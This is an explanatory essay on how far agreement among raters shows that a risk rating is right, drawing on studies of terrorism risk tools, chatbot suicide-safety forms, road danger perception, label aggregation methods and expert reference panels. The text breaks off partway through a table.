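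Duits and Kempes (2023), in *Interrater and intra-rater reliability of the VERA-2R tool*, had two trained researchers assess 30 people with terrorism convictions in the Netherlands from their judicial files. The intraclass correlation was 0.81 for the final judgement (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.91). It was 0.95 for a history of violent crime, which assessors can look up, but only 0.31 for whether a person had changed their view of the enemy, which they have to infer.

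One researcher also assessed 33 cases twice, at least six months apart. The intraclass correlation between her two final judgements was 0.83, hardly higher than the 0.81 between two people. If these figures are typical, most of the remaining disagreement comes from inconsistency within each assessor rather than lasting differences of opinion between assessors. This conclusion is tentative, because only one person repeated the assessments and both estimates are imprecise.

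Two features of the study made agreement easier. Duits and Kempes told the second assessor which source the first had used for each indicator, so the two were less likely to rely on conflicting reports. If a file contained no information about an indicator, both assessors scored it 0, the same as "low" or "not present". Two assessors with no information about someone's paramilitary training would therefore appear to agree that there was little or none.

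Professionals in the field usually have to find and weigh the evidence themselves, preferably with an interview as well as a file. Duits and Kempes note that risk assessment tools are often less reliable in the field than among highly trained raters. The study also measured agreement about how dangerous people were, but not about the risk management plans that assessors write afterwards. Two assessors who both choose "high" may disagree about whether the person needs closer supervision or a rehabilitation programme.

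### Does structure remove disagreement or settle it by rule?

A structured procedure doesn't guarantee agreement. The water assessors had one, and so did the psychiatrists, with a description for every score. Agreement seems to depend on whether the rules cover the points on which people disagree. A risk matrix specifies how to combine likelihood and consequences but not which harm to consider, which is where the water assessors differed. The form Bentley and colleagues used was much more specific about what to look for.

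Some structure in a rating form removes disagreement by catching oversights. A clinician who forgot to check whether the chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts will notice when the form has an item for it. The clinician then has better information and would probably welcome the correction.

Other rules can make experts' ratings match without changing their opinions. The psychiatrists disagreed about whether a chatbot must remind users that it is an AI. On the VERA-MH form, a missing reminder counts as "suboptimal but low potential for harm". Expert A would have to mark down a reply without a reminder, even if A thought it was fine. Expert C would have to rate the omission as unlikely to cause harm, even if C considered it serious.

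That can still be a good way to run a safety test. Chatbot developers need to know what the test requires, and the form draws on clinical guidelines, research, and comments from clinicians and people who have had suicidal thoughts. But Bentley and colleagues say there are no universal guidelines yet for what a chatbot must do when a user is at risk of suicide. Other competent clinicians might therefore have chosen some of the rules differently. The alpha of 0.77 measures how consistently people applied the rules, not how many clinicians would endorse them.

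A simple experiment could separate the two effects. Clinicians would first rate each conversation by their own standards, then complete the form and say whether they accepted its result. If their own ratings moved closer together after they used the form, the form would have reduced real disagreement. If only the form's results converged, its rules would have produced the agreement without changing the clinicians' judgments. Clinicians from several organisations would need to take part, because colleagues who have trained together may agree before they see the form.

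## Does agreement show that a risk rating is right?

A detailed form can bring clinicians into agreement, but they may agree on a wrong answer. Reliability is how closely ratings match one another, and accuracy is how closely they match the truth. Kappa, alpha and the intraclass correlation all measure reliability, so they can't detect a mistake that every rater makes. Checking accuracy requires outside evidence about the danger, such as a record of accidents.

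### Ratings and accident records

Watts and Quimby (1980), in *Aspects of Road Layout That Affect Drivers' Perception and Risk Taking*, had 60 members of the British public drive a 16-mile route. At 45 points along it, the drivers called out a rating of the chance of a near miss, on an 11-point scale from no chance to a good chance. A near miss meant someone had to brake or swerve hard. The researchers compared the ratings with the number of daylight injury accidents near each point over four years, divided by the traffic there.

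The rank correlation between the ratings and the accident rates was only 0.37. Random differences between drivers can't explain this low correlation. The published coefficient of concordance (0.34) implies that two drivers' rankings typically had a correlation of about 0.33. The average of 60 such drivers has a reliability of about 0.97 by the Spearman-Brown formula. Another 60 drivers would therefore have put the sites in nearly the same order, and that order would have matched the accident record about as poorly.

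A rural crossroads with traffic lights was the second most dangerous site, with five injury accidents, but the drivers ranked it in the middle of the list. They ranked a level crossing and a hump-back bridge among the riskiest sites, though neither had any recorded accidents. Watts and Quimby suggest that level crossings still had a bad reputation from well-publicised accidents that happened when automatic barriers were new.

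However, the accident record is a rough measure of danger. No site had more than eight accidents, and the published ranks imply that 15 of the 45 had none. A site that averages one accident every four years will have none in 37% of four-year periods. If the accident rates had a reliability of 0.5, which is only a guess, the correlation between the ratings and the true rates would be about 0.37 / √(0.97 × 0.5) = 0.53.

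The drivers' sense of risk may also have changed the accident record. Watts and Quimby point out that the bridge may have had no accidents because it looked dangerous and people slowed down. An accident rate measures the risk that remains after drivers have responded to what they see, which may not be the risk they rated.

The drivers did respond to one real source of danger. At 16 sites where they could choose their own speed, the researchers calculated a safety margin by subtracting the car's stopping distance from the distance the driver could see. The drivers gave higher ratings to sites with smaller margins (rank correlation 0.80). They seem to have judged visible dangers well and missed others, such as a side road hidden by a line of trees.

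Charlton, Starkey and colleagues (2014) found a similar blind spot in New Zealand. In *What's the Risk?*, they showed 69 people videos of rural roads in a driving simulator. The viewers moved a pointer between "Safe" and "Unsafe" as they watched, and gave nearly the same ratings when a stretch of road appeared twice. But across 77 locations, their average ratings had a correlation of only 0.08 with an official risk score. Without the 20 intersections, the correlation was 0.77. The viewers rated intersections as moderately risky at most, but some had official scores far above those of every other location.

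This score comes from a formula that combines 13 features of the road, not from a count of crashes. Five of those features, including curves and lane width, explained nearly 80% of the variation in the viewers' ratings. The 0.77 therefore shows that drivers and engineers respond to many of the same features, but both could still be wrong about how many crashes happen. The formula could also exaggerate the danger of intersections.

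The viewers also underrated ditches and power poles, compared with the official score. When Charlton and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten other people, none of them looked at a prominent ditch beside the road. The researchers suggest that drivers think about what could cause a crash and neglect what would make it worse. If so, a large panel could agree that a road is fairly safe because everyone overlooked the same ditch.

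### Watching a road and driving it

Risk ratings can also depend on whether people drive a road or watch it on video. In *The role of control in risk perception on rural roads* (Starkey and Charlton, 2020), 13 people drove a 180-kilometre route and rated the risk at 13 places, while 14 others rated the same places from video. The video observers gave higher ratings overall, and the difference was statistically significant at four places, all straight roads with good visibility.

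Both groups could be right, because they may have been rating different risks. The drivers could slow down whenever they felt unsafe, but the observers were watching a car that someone else controlled. The observers' average ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with the official road score, compared with 0.28 for the drivers', but 13 places are too few to show which group's ratings match the score better.

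The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier comparison by Charlton and colleagues, probably with many of the same drivers, found a difference in the same direction that could easily be due to chance. Still, if the effect is real, adding more video observers won't reveal it, because two large panels could agree perfectly and both give straight roads higher ratings than drivers do.

### Why a majority might be right

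The best general reason to trust agreement is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose several raters must decide whether a scene is dangerous. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote will be right 65% of the time with three raters, 75% with 11, and 98% with 101. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. With more tosses, it is more likely that most come up right.

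Treating agreement as evidence that a rating is right assumes that raters' errors are independent, and that assumption is weak. Raters who never speak to one another can still make the same mistake because they have the same misleading evidence or the same training. A hot or noisy room can also impair everyone's judgement at once.

For example, suppose that 80% of scenes look about as dangerous as they are, and each rater judges these correctly 70% of the time. The other 20% are misleading, and each rater judges them correctly only 30% of the time. One rater will judge 62% of all scenes correctly on average. The majority of a very large panel will be right about nearly all the ordinary scenes and wrong about nearly all the misleading ones, so it will judge about 80% of scenes correctly. Adding raters improves overall accuracy, but never past 80%, and it makes the majority more likely to be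 wrong on misleading scenes.

The amount of agreement doesn't show which scenes are misleading. Two raters give the same answer 58% of the time on both ordinary and misleading scenes, because in each case 70% of raters choose one answer and 30% choose the other. But the 70% are right about ordinary scenes and wrong about misleading ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a version of the theorem that allows for shared evidence, and conclude that large groups are fallible but still better than small ones.

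### How much error can averaging remove?

Shared mistakes limit numerical ratings in the same way. Suppose each rater's error has a standard deviation of σ, and any two raters' errors have a correlation of r. The sum of n errors contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by n² gives

variance of the mean = rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/n

More raters shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. If σ is 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100 and r is 0.25, the first term is 0.25 × 400 = 100. The typical error of the average can therefore never fall below 10 points:

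| Number of raters | Typical error if r = 0 | Typical error if r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 13.2 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 11.4 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10.1 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 10.0 |

If the errors of n raters have correlation r, the raters together are as accurate as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) raters with independent errors. With r = 0.25, even an unlimited number of raters is only as accurate as four independent ones. The formula comes from Clemen and Winkler, and Broomell and Budescu give it in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*. Clemen and Winkler's paper, *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reports that the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly when the sources depend on one another.

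Researchers can't tell from the ratings alone how large the shared error is. In the example, the ratings of one scene would have a standard deviation of about 17 points, which doesn't include the shared error because that error moves all the ratings together. A researcher with 100 raters would calculate a standard error of 1.7 points, although the average is typically wrong by about 10. The same applies to the dashcam photographs, whose averages had a standard error of about 1.2 points. That figure is a measure of how closely another panel would match the first, and it would be just as small if both panels had misjudged the speed of the car.

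Broomell and Budescu cite studies in which experts' judgements correlated at 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures don't measure r, because experts who are all correct will also agree. Estimating r requires true answers for at least some cases. Without them, a researcher can still look for raters with different information. Someone who has cycled through a junction every day may improve the average more than fifty more people who have seen only the photograph.

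### Two raters who have shared their reasons

Philosophers have studied what two people should do if they are equally capable, have the same evidence and still disagree after discussing it fully. They call such people epistemic peers.

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who each work out their share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. When they disagreed in the past, each was right equally often, so Christensen argues that both should now consider the two answers about equally likely. Similarly, he concludes that two weather forecasters with equally good records who put the chance of rain at 55% and 45% should each move towards the other's estimate.

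In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) defends the same position, which he calls the equal weight view. He imagines two equally good judges who disagree about which horse won a race. If one judge could reasonably be 70% confident of being right, simply because the race looked that way to them, they would have some evidence of being the better judge. After enough such disagreements, they could conclude that they were superior without ever checking who had won, which Elga considers absurd.

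The main rival is the right-reasons view, which Elga connects with the philosopher Thomas Kelly. It holds that if the evidence supports one side, the person who read it correctly may keep their opinion and the other should change theirs. Even if two people are equally good judges in general, one can judge a particular case better than the other.

The two views differ on how raters should respond to disagreement about the pedestrian at the kerb. Suppose two raters have compared everything they noticed, but one still puts the chance that the pedestrian steps out at 2% and the other at 20%. On the equal weight view, both should move towards the middle, perhaps to 11%. On the right-reasons view, if the pedestrian's posture really supports an estimate of 2%, the rater who said 2% can keep that estimate.

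The right-reasons view seems correct about what the evidence supports, but it is hard to apply because each rater thinks their own reading of the posture is correct. The equal weight view is more useful to someone who can't tell which rater made the mistake. A person running a panel usually can't tell, at least until the raters have a record of right and wrong answers.

Elga's equal weight rule still allows people to discount some answers. According to the passage quoted in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, the rule depends on what someone would have thought beforehand about a disagreement in those circumstances. Most people would say in advance that anyone who rates a car about to hit a child as a 1 has probably misread the scale, so they can discount that rating without claiming to be better judges in general.

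If both raters followed the equal weight view before submitting their ratings and changed their answers to 11%, a researcher might mistake the identical ratings for independent confirmation. Elga also considers the objection that a person with 99 peers would have to give their own judgement a weight of only one in a hundred. A panel whose members all did this before answering would lose the separate judgements that make averaging useful. Researchers should therefore record each person's rating before any discussion.

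People who disagree can call both opinions reasonable and each keep their own. Christensen tests this "live-and-let-live" attitude with two doctors who have studied the same patient. One is 65% confident in a theory because it is simpler, and the other is 65% confident in a rival theory because it fits the data slightly better. The treatment based on the simpler theory is excruciatingly painful. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for the first doctor to prescribe it while admitting that the other's opposite conclusion had just as much support.

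He compares ways of weighing the evidence by how accurate the resulting beliefs are. If the colleague's way is equally accurate, the doctor has no reason to favour their own conclusion, and if it is less accurate, the two opinions aren't equally reasonable. The argument works because there is a fact about what is wrong with the patient. But a risk rating may combine likelihood, severity and acceptability, and it isn't clear that there is such a fact about all three.

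### Which parts of a risk rating can be wrong?

A question about likelihood has a true answer if it asks for a frequency. Of 1,000 pedestrians standing at a kerb like this one and looking at their phones, some number will step out in front of a car. Perhaps nobody has counted them, and the answer depends on what "like this one" means. But if two raters agree on that meaning and one says 20 while the other says 200, at least one is wrong.

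Judging severity involves both facts and values. Hospital and police records can show how often a collision at a given speed kills a pedestrian, but not whether losing a leg is worse than a one-in-ten chance of dying. Two raters who know the same injury statistics could therefore reasonably rate the same collision differently.

Acceptability depends even more on values, so two drivers could agree on every fact about the pedestrian and still give different ratings. Philosophers use the term "faultless disagreement" for a dispute in which neither side has made a mistake, and matters of taste are the usual example. Whether disagreements about acceptable risk are faultless is controversial, because some people would say that a driver who endangers a stranger to save a few seconds is simply wrong. Accident statistics alone couldn't settle that dispute, although a driver who accepted the risk only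 because they thought it was one in a million could learn from the statistics that it was higher.

Condorcet's theorem about majority votes applies only if there is a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If 900 of 1,000 people say that a risk is acceptable, their answers are good evidence of what people will accept. But they don't show that the risk ought to be accepted in the way that 900 independent measurements could show that a bridge is too weak.

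A rule can create a correct answer. Once a company decides to accept no more than a one-in-10,000 chance of serious injury, whether a machine exceeds that limit is a factual question, and an inspector can get it wrong. The choice of limit is still a value judgement. Some of the disagreement between the three psychiatrists was about a choice like this.

### Noise or information?

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein treat differences between professional judgements mainly as unwanted noise. For questions with a true answer, simple arithmetic supports them:

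average squared error = (error of the average)² + variance of the ratings

Suppose the true frequency is 30 in 1,000, and three raters say 40, 50 and 60. Their average is 50, which is 20 too high, and the variance is 67. The average squared error is the square of 20 plus the variance, or 400 + 67 = 467. If all three had said 50, it would have been 400. Removing the spread around an average makes the ratings more accurate overall, even if nobody knows the true frequency.

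But most of the error in this example is shared by the raters, and agreement doesn't remove it. Agreement can even increase the error. If the rater who said 60 is the boss and the others copy that answer, the average squared error rises to 900. Reducing noise is safe only if the method doesn't also pull the average away from the truth.

The argument from fairness doesn't require a true answer. Like a prison sentence, an insurance premium shouldn't depend on who happens to get the file, even if nobody can say exactly what the right premium is.

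Researchers who study ratings of language often see disagreement as information. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, argue that a majority vote can hide lasting differences in people's values and experience. They cite work by Aroyo and Welty linking disagreement to ambiguity in the text. They also cite a study by Patton and colleagues in which graduate students labelled gang-related tweets differently from people in the communities the tweets discussed. The community members drew on their own experience, but they would be outvoted on a typical panel of online workers.

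That example matters for factual questions as well as for values. A tweet either refers to a real shooting or it doesn't, and local people may be more likely to know which. If most of the panel misunderstands the same slang, their errors are correlated, and treating the minority's answers as noise would remove the only sign that the majority is wrong.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also provide some evidence that disagreement isn't just random. They trained a model to predict, from the text of a social media post, how much people would disagree about whether it was hate speech. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the actual disagreement. Careless clicks alone shouldn't be predictable from the text. But disagreement is always low when nearly everyone calls a post harmless, so a model could do fairly well just by recognising obviously harmless posts. The result is therefore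 weak evidence of how much of the disagreement comes from people's values.

Both positions are right about some kinds of spread. If a rater gives the same scene a 3 on Monday and a 7 on Tuesday for no reason, the difference is noise, whatever the question was. If two raters consistently disagree about a frequency, at least one is wrong, but a researcher can still learn from their disagreement that the scene is hard to judge or that the picture leaves something out. If they consistently disagree about how much risk is acceptable, averaging their answers hides a difference in values that someone will have to settle.

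An institution may need to treat the same disagreement as information at one stage and as noise at another. A city that asked its residents how much risk they would accept outside a school would learn more from the full range of answers than from the average. Once it had used those answers to set a speed limit, it would want every police officer to enforce the limit the same way.

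## How can a reference standard be built when raters diverge?

The correct answer depends on what the reference standard is for. Suppose ten people rate a pedestrian who is standing at a kerb and looking away from the traffic, on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5 (very dangerous). Five answer 2 and five answer 4. If the standard is meant to predict harm, the correct answer depends on how often pedestrians like this one get hurt, and all ten people could be wrong. If it is meant to predict how people will feel, perhaps so a taxi company can avoid frightening its passengers, the correct answer is that people are split. If it is meant to apply a written policy, such as a driving school's rule that any pedestrian looking away from the traffic is a 4, the correct answer is 4, even if all ten people think it should be 2.

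Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, 2021) distinguish "descriptive" labeling, which surveys what raters believe, from "prescriptive" labeling, in which raters consistently apply one written belief. They argue that anyone who collects labels should choose openly between the two. Vague instructions produce labels that neither measure raters' beliefs well nor reflect one rule applied consistently. A standard for predicting harm fits neither category, because its correct answers come from outside the panel.

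### Votes, averages and experts

The usual methods give very different standards for the pedestrian scene:

| Method | Standard for the scene |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | None, because of the tie |
| Mean | 3 |
| Expert adjudication | Probably 2 or 4, depending on the expert |
| Dawid-Skene model | 2 or 4, depending on how the ten people rated other scenes |
| Soft label | 50% for 2 and 50% for 4 |
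| Separate standards by group | 2 for one group and 4 for another, if the split follows group lines |
| Cautious rule | 4 |
| Removal | None |

If the public is evenly split, adding an eleventh rater to break the tie in the majority vote would make the standard depend entirely on who that rater was. Small panels have a similar problem even when opinion leans one way. If 60% of people would answer 2 and 40% would answer 4, a panel of three has a 35% chance of producing a majority for 4. Two such panels would set different standards for the same scene 46% of the time.

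Majority votes can also make a standard inconsistent, because different people usually rate different items. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues point out that two sentences containing the same phrase can get opposite labels if most of one panel finds the phrase offensive and most of the other doesn't.

Five of the ten raters chose 2 and five chose 4, so the mean is 3, which nobody chose. The mean has the smallest average squared distance from the ratings: 1, whereas choosing either 2 or 4 would give an average of 2. If the raters were all estimating the same quantity with some error, 3 would be a sensible estimate. But if five people think the driver can carry on and five think the driver should brake, 3 represents neither view. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* calls averages of conflicting expert ratings "arithmetic compromises" for this reason.

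Asking each person for a range can show whether the compromise is acceptable. In *Judgment Sieve*, raters gave the lowest and highest rating they would accept for each item. If the people who answered 2 would accept anything from 1 to 3, and the people who answered 4 would accept anything from 3 to 5, then everyone would accept a 3. No one would accept it if each group were willing to accept only its original answer.

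An organisation can also ask an expert to settle the dispute. This may well improve accuracy if the expert has better information, such as the rest of the video. An expert who sees only the same picture adds one more opinion, and the spread among water assessors and psychiatrists suggests that the result could depend heavily on which expert is available. The person who wrote a policy is a natural choice for settling disputes about it, but a safety engineer has no obvious advantage in predicting how passengers will feel.

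Experts who review only disputed items will miss the mistakes that all the raters share. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* describes a partial safeguard. Five emergency doctors read ECGs, and the standard was any reading that at least three of them agreed on. A cardiologist decided the cases without a majority and also reviewed a random sample of the cases the majority had called negative.

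### The Dawid-Skene model

In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a more elaborate method for estimating patients' true responses from recorded answers. It assumes that each item has one true label, which nobody observes, and that each rater has their own error rates. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) compares the true label to a signal that passes through a separate noisy channel for each rater.

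If researchers knew the error rates, they could estimate the true labels, and if they knew the true labels, they could count each rater's errors. They know neither, so the method alternates between the two. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used it to label videos for boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration, describes the steps roughly like this:

1. Estimate the correct label for each item from the raters' answers.
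2. Treat those labels as correct and calculate each rater's error rates.
3. Estimate the labels again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error rates are low enough or a set number of rounds is over.

In step 3, the probability that an item's true label is k is proportional to

(share of items with label k) × (chance of rater 1's answer if the truth is k) × (chance of rater 2's answer if the truth is k) × …

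Multiplying the chances like this is valid only if the raters' errors are independent given the true label. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies this independence as the model's key assumption.

The pedestrian scene is evenly split, so the result depends on how the same people rated other scenes. Suppose the five who answered 4 are generally strict and the five who answered 2 are generally lenient. Many other people rated those other scenes too, and most of them were lenient. For simplicity, suppose also that the only labels are 2 and 4 and that they are equally common. The method might then estimate these error rates:

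| | Answers 4 when the estimated truth is 2 | Answers 2 when the estimated truth is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Each lenient rater | 5% | 5% |
| Each strict rater | 30% | 5% |

If the pedestrian scene is really a 2, a lenient rater had a 95% chance of answering 2 and a strict rater had a 30% chance of answering 4. If it is really a 4, those chances were 5% and 95%. One lenient and one strict rater together therefore favour 2 by a factor of

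(0.95 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.95) = 6

With five of each, the odds that the scene is a 2 are 6⁵ to 1, or 7,776 to 1, so the method turns an even split into near certainty.

If most of the other raters had been strict, the method would have estimated that lenient people miss dangers. With the error rates swapped, the same ten ratings of the pedestrian give odds of 7,776 to 1 in favour of 4.

This can happen even if the strict raters understood every scene and simply accepted less risk than most people. Because the model allows only one true label per scene, it treats a consistent minority view as a high error rate, which also reduces those raters' influence on other scenes. The odds are also far too extreme, because five people with the same standards aren't independent sources of evidence.

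The method is much better suited to finding careless raters. Someone who clicks at random will have high error rates everywhere, and the method will rightly discount their answers. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, prove that the method's error rate can become exponentially small if the model is right. They also warn that the method may perform poorly when the model is wrong, and that majority voting is more robust.

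With very few raters, the method needs information beyond their labels. When two raters disagree, their labels alone give little indication of which one is wrong. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method to combine the labels of two AI models, and started it from 400 labels by people.

### Keeping the split

A soft label records the share of raters who chose each rating, such as 50% for 2 and 50% for 4, so the mean or majority can still be calculated later. However, it doesn't show why people disagreed, so five careless raters and five people with a serious objection look the same.

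Soft labels from small panels are also imprecise. With ten raters, an estimate of 50% has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Röttger and colleagues say that collecting a representative distribution of beliefs takes dozens or even hundreds of people per item. They mention a study by Sap and colleagues that collected toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 examples.

Keeping each person's answers under an anonymous identifier is even better, because it shows whether the same people are always strict. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained AI models to predict each annotator's answers separately, then combined the predictions. Across seven tasks, this method predicted the majority label at least as well as training on majority labels did.

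*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* reports less success with HateXplain. On posts where annotators were split between "offensive" and "hateful", accuracy was 59.5% when a model learned from majority labels, 60.5% with soft labels and 55.3% with individual answers. The amount of data per annotator may explain the last result. One of the collections that Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues used had 18 annotators who labelled about 4,800 posts each on average, while the HateXplain model included people who had labelled as few as 50.

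Separate standards for each group make sense if raters disagree between groups but mostly agree within them. If the people who answered 2 are all experienced drivers and those who answered 4 are all learners, each group has a clear standard. If both groups are split, separating them doesn't resolve the disagreement. Each group also needs its own full panel, and someone still has to choose which standard to apply.

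Sometimes the purpose determines that choice. Röttger and colleagues cite a study by Arora and colleagues in which women journalists labelled harassment aimed at women journalists. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* similarly recommends that people from targeted communities judge hateful posts about them. It acknowledges that the people most hurt by such posts would then have to read more of them, and it calls for fair pay, content warnings and mental-health support.

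### Taking the higher ratings or removing the scene

A cautious rule takes the higher ratings, so the pedestrian scene is a 4. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a similar rule in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, a study of automated driving. Annotators compared the path planned by driving software with an expert's path through the same scene and said whether the software's path added a threat. To test how well an AI model could spot these threats, the researchers counted a scene as threatening if at least one of three annotators said so.

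Labeling a scene dangerous if any one rater sees a threat makes sense when missing a danger is much worse than raising a false alarm, but larger panels raise more false alarms. If each rater independently has a 10% chance of seeing a threat that isn't there, a panel of three will wrongly label about 27% of safe scenes as dangerous, and a panel of ten about 65%. Requiring a fixed share of the panel to see a threat, such as 30%, would prevent this increase.

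Removing a split scene raises reported agreement even though no rater has changed their mind. Suppose 95% of rater pairs agree on each of 80 scenes, and another 20 scenes are split like the pedestrian scene, with only 44% of pairs agreeing on each. Average agreement is 85%, but it rises to 95% if researchers remove the 20 split scenes.

Leaving out the scenes that divide raters is also likely to make the test easier. When Sun and colleagues did this, one AI model's accuracy rose from 72% to 100%. They conclude that much of its earlier error reflected ambiguity in the human labels. That is plausible, but the accuracy figures for the remaining scenes suggest there were only about 14. Scenes that divide people may also be hard for other reasons, and a test without them can't show how a driver or a machine would handle them.

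*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed relatively few items and published the details. Its test questions are about how a robot shown at work in an AI-generated image should respond to an instruction, for example by proceeding, refusing, asking a question or taking a precaution. AI models drafted the reference answers, then a human expert and another AI model, GPT-6-astra, separately checked each one.

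| Outcome | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Started with | 1,697 | 100% |
| Expert and AI both approved the answer | 1,545 | 91.0% |
| Experts reviewed the answer again | 152 | 9.0% |
| – kept unchanged | 16 | 0.9% |
| – revised and kept | 71 | 4.2% |
| – removed | 65 | 3.8% |

These figures don't show how often people disagreed. An item went to a second review if the expert and the AI model gave different verdicts (126 items) or if both marked the answer wrong (26 items). If both approved the answer, the item passed without further review, even if another expert would have rejected it.

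Three other experts later chose responses for 320 examples without seeing the reference answers. Fleiss' kappa was 0.84 for single images and 0.81 for sequences of images. The removal of 65 items can't explain much of this agreement, because putting them all back would have lowered the share of matching answers by less than four percentage points, even if experts never agreed about any of them. The bigger problem is that the removed items may have included some of the situations in which it is hardest to say what a robot should do, although some may just have had bad images.

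The three experts could also mark more than one response as acceptable, and did so for about one example in ten. This was rare when the reference answer was to refuse (2% of single images) but more common when it was to ask a question (18%). Recording every acceptable response is a useful alternative to removing an item, because it keeps the item in the test without treating one answer as the only right one.

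### How many raters are enough?

The Spearman-Brown formula can also show how many raters a panel needs. If R is the single-rater reliability and T is the target for the reliability of the mean, the number of raters is

k = T(1 − R) / (R(1 − T))

Ratings of the photographs of ordinary traffic in Germany had a single-rater reliability of about 0.13, so reaching a reliability of 0.90 requires about 60 raters (0.90 × 0.87 / (0.13 × 0.10)).

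| Raters per scene | Reliability of the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.60 |
| 27 | 0.80 |
| 60 | 0.90 |

Studies of this kind commonly use three raters, but another panel of three would often rank photographs like these quite differently.

If the photographs had covered a wider range of danger, raising the single-rater reliability to 0.59, averaging seven raters would have been enough to reach a reliability of 0.90. But each photograph's average would have had a standard error of about 8 points out of 100, compared with about 3 for 60 raters. Seven raters could therefore tell an empty car park from an imminent crash, but not whether a particular junction should be rated 40 or 50.

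Adding raters makes the mean rating more stable but doesn't remove real disagreement. In the study of British streets by Parkinson and colleagues, two people who saw the same photograph differed by an average of 1.17 points on a five-point scale. That gap would stay about the same if thousands more people from the same population rated each photograph.

Some of these differences could be momentary, but evidence from another subject suggests that many such differences last. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) had people rate scenarios that could provoke emotions, split each person's scenarios into two halves, and measured how that person's ratings departed from the consensus in each half. The departures in the two halves had a correlation of 0.659, whereas momentary lapses alone would have produced a correlation close to zero. Part of the correlation may come from level differences, and ratings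 of risk may be less stable than ratings of emotional scenarios.

### What medicine does without a definitive test

Doctors often have to evaluate a new test for a disease when no existing test can show for certain who has it. One solution is a panel of experts who review each patient's records and decide on a diagnosis. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies that did this. Among the studies that reported panel size, 46% used panels of two and 29% used panels of three.

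Only 36% of the studies explained how they handled disagreements. Some panels asked another expert, while others took a majority vote, discussed the case or looked for more information. One study counted the disease as absent when its panel disagreed, whereas a cautious rule would count it as present.

Two studies of feverish children and other patients show how much the choice of rule can matter. *Bacterial vs viral etiology of fever* and *Host biomarkers and combinatorial scores* both used three experts to decide whether an infection was bacterial or viral:

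| Experts' first answers | *Bacterial vs viral etiology of fever* | *Host biomarkers and combinatorial scores* |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterial, bacterial, bacterial | Bacterial | Bacterial |
| Bacterial, bacterial, viral | Suspected bacterial | Bacterial |
| Bacterial, viral, can't tell | Indeterminate, and left out of the accuracy figures | The undecided expert must choose, and the majority wins |

Leaving out indeterminate patients can make a new test look better, because the test may also misclassify the patients who confuse experts. Forcing the undecided expert to choose keeps those patients but hides the expert's doubt. *Host biomarkers and combinatorial scores* partly addresses this by checking whether its findings held under other definitions of the standard, including one based on laboratory evidence of bacteria.

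Panels also differ in what they record. In *From risk classification to clinical action*, a study of diabetic foot ulcers, five specialists assessed every case independently. The researchers kept those votes, and the panel then discussed its disagreements until all five approved the standard. The five specialists in *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Analyzing Oral Mucosal Lesions* also had to agree unanimously, but they discussed the images together from the start. They kept no individual ratings, so nobody can tell whether they agreed immediately or one confident surgeon persuaded the other four.

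In about 27% of the medical studies that Bertens and colleagues reviewed, the expert panel could see what had happened to the patient afterwards. A panel rating traffic scenes for harm could watch the next ten seconds of the video or consult accident records. A single outcome proves little, because most dangerous moments don't end in a crash, but the panel can use it to correct some mistakes that everyone made from the original picture.

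Panels are useful as a standard only if other researchers can see how they worked. *The LEADING guideline* (Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues, 2025) lists 20 items that studies using expert panels should report, including what information the experts had and what procedure they followed. The 30 published studies checked against this list omitted a third of the items on average.

### Does training uncover agreement or impose it?

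Training with examples can make raters much more consistent. In the driving study by Sun and colleagues, five people, including three researchers from the project, labelled 151 scenes. Only one researcher knew the project's full list of threats, and the other two at first labelled the scenes about as inconsistently as the two outsiders. Their labels became much more consistent after Sun and colleagues added more examples to the instructions, and the three researchers reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71. The outsiders didn't get the same training, so the study doesn't show how well it works for people outside the project.

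Some of the training probably revealed agreement that already existed. The outsiders had trouble telling from a line drawn on an image how a car would move. In other cases, annotators seem to have mistaken a two-way road for a one-way road, or overlooked a small swerve because they hadn't zoomed in.

However, annotators also learned from the examples when to count a possible future danger as a threat. Reasonable drivers could decide this differently, depending on how cautious they think one should be. Sun and colleagues say that the examples "define the intended safety preference".

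Röttger and colleagues provide clearer evidence that instructions can create agreement by convention. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups and asked each group to label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the tweet is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
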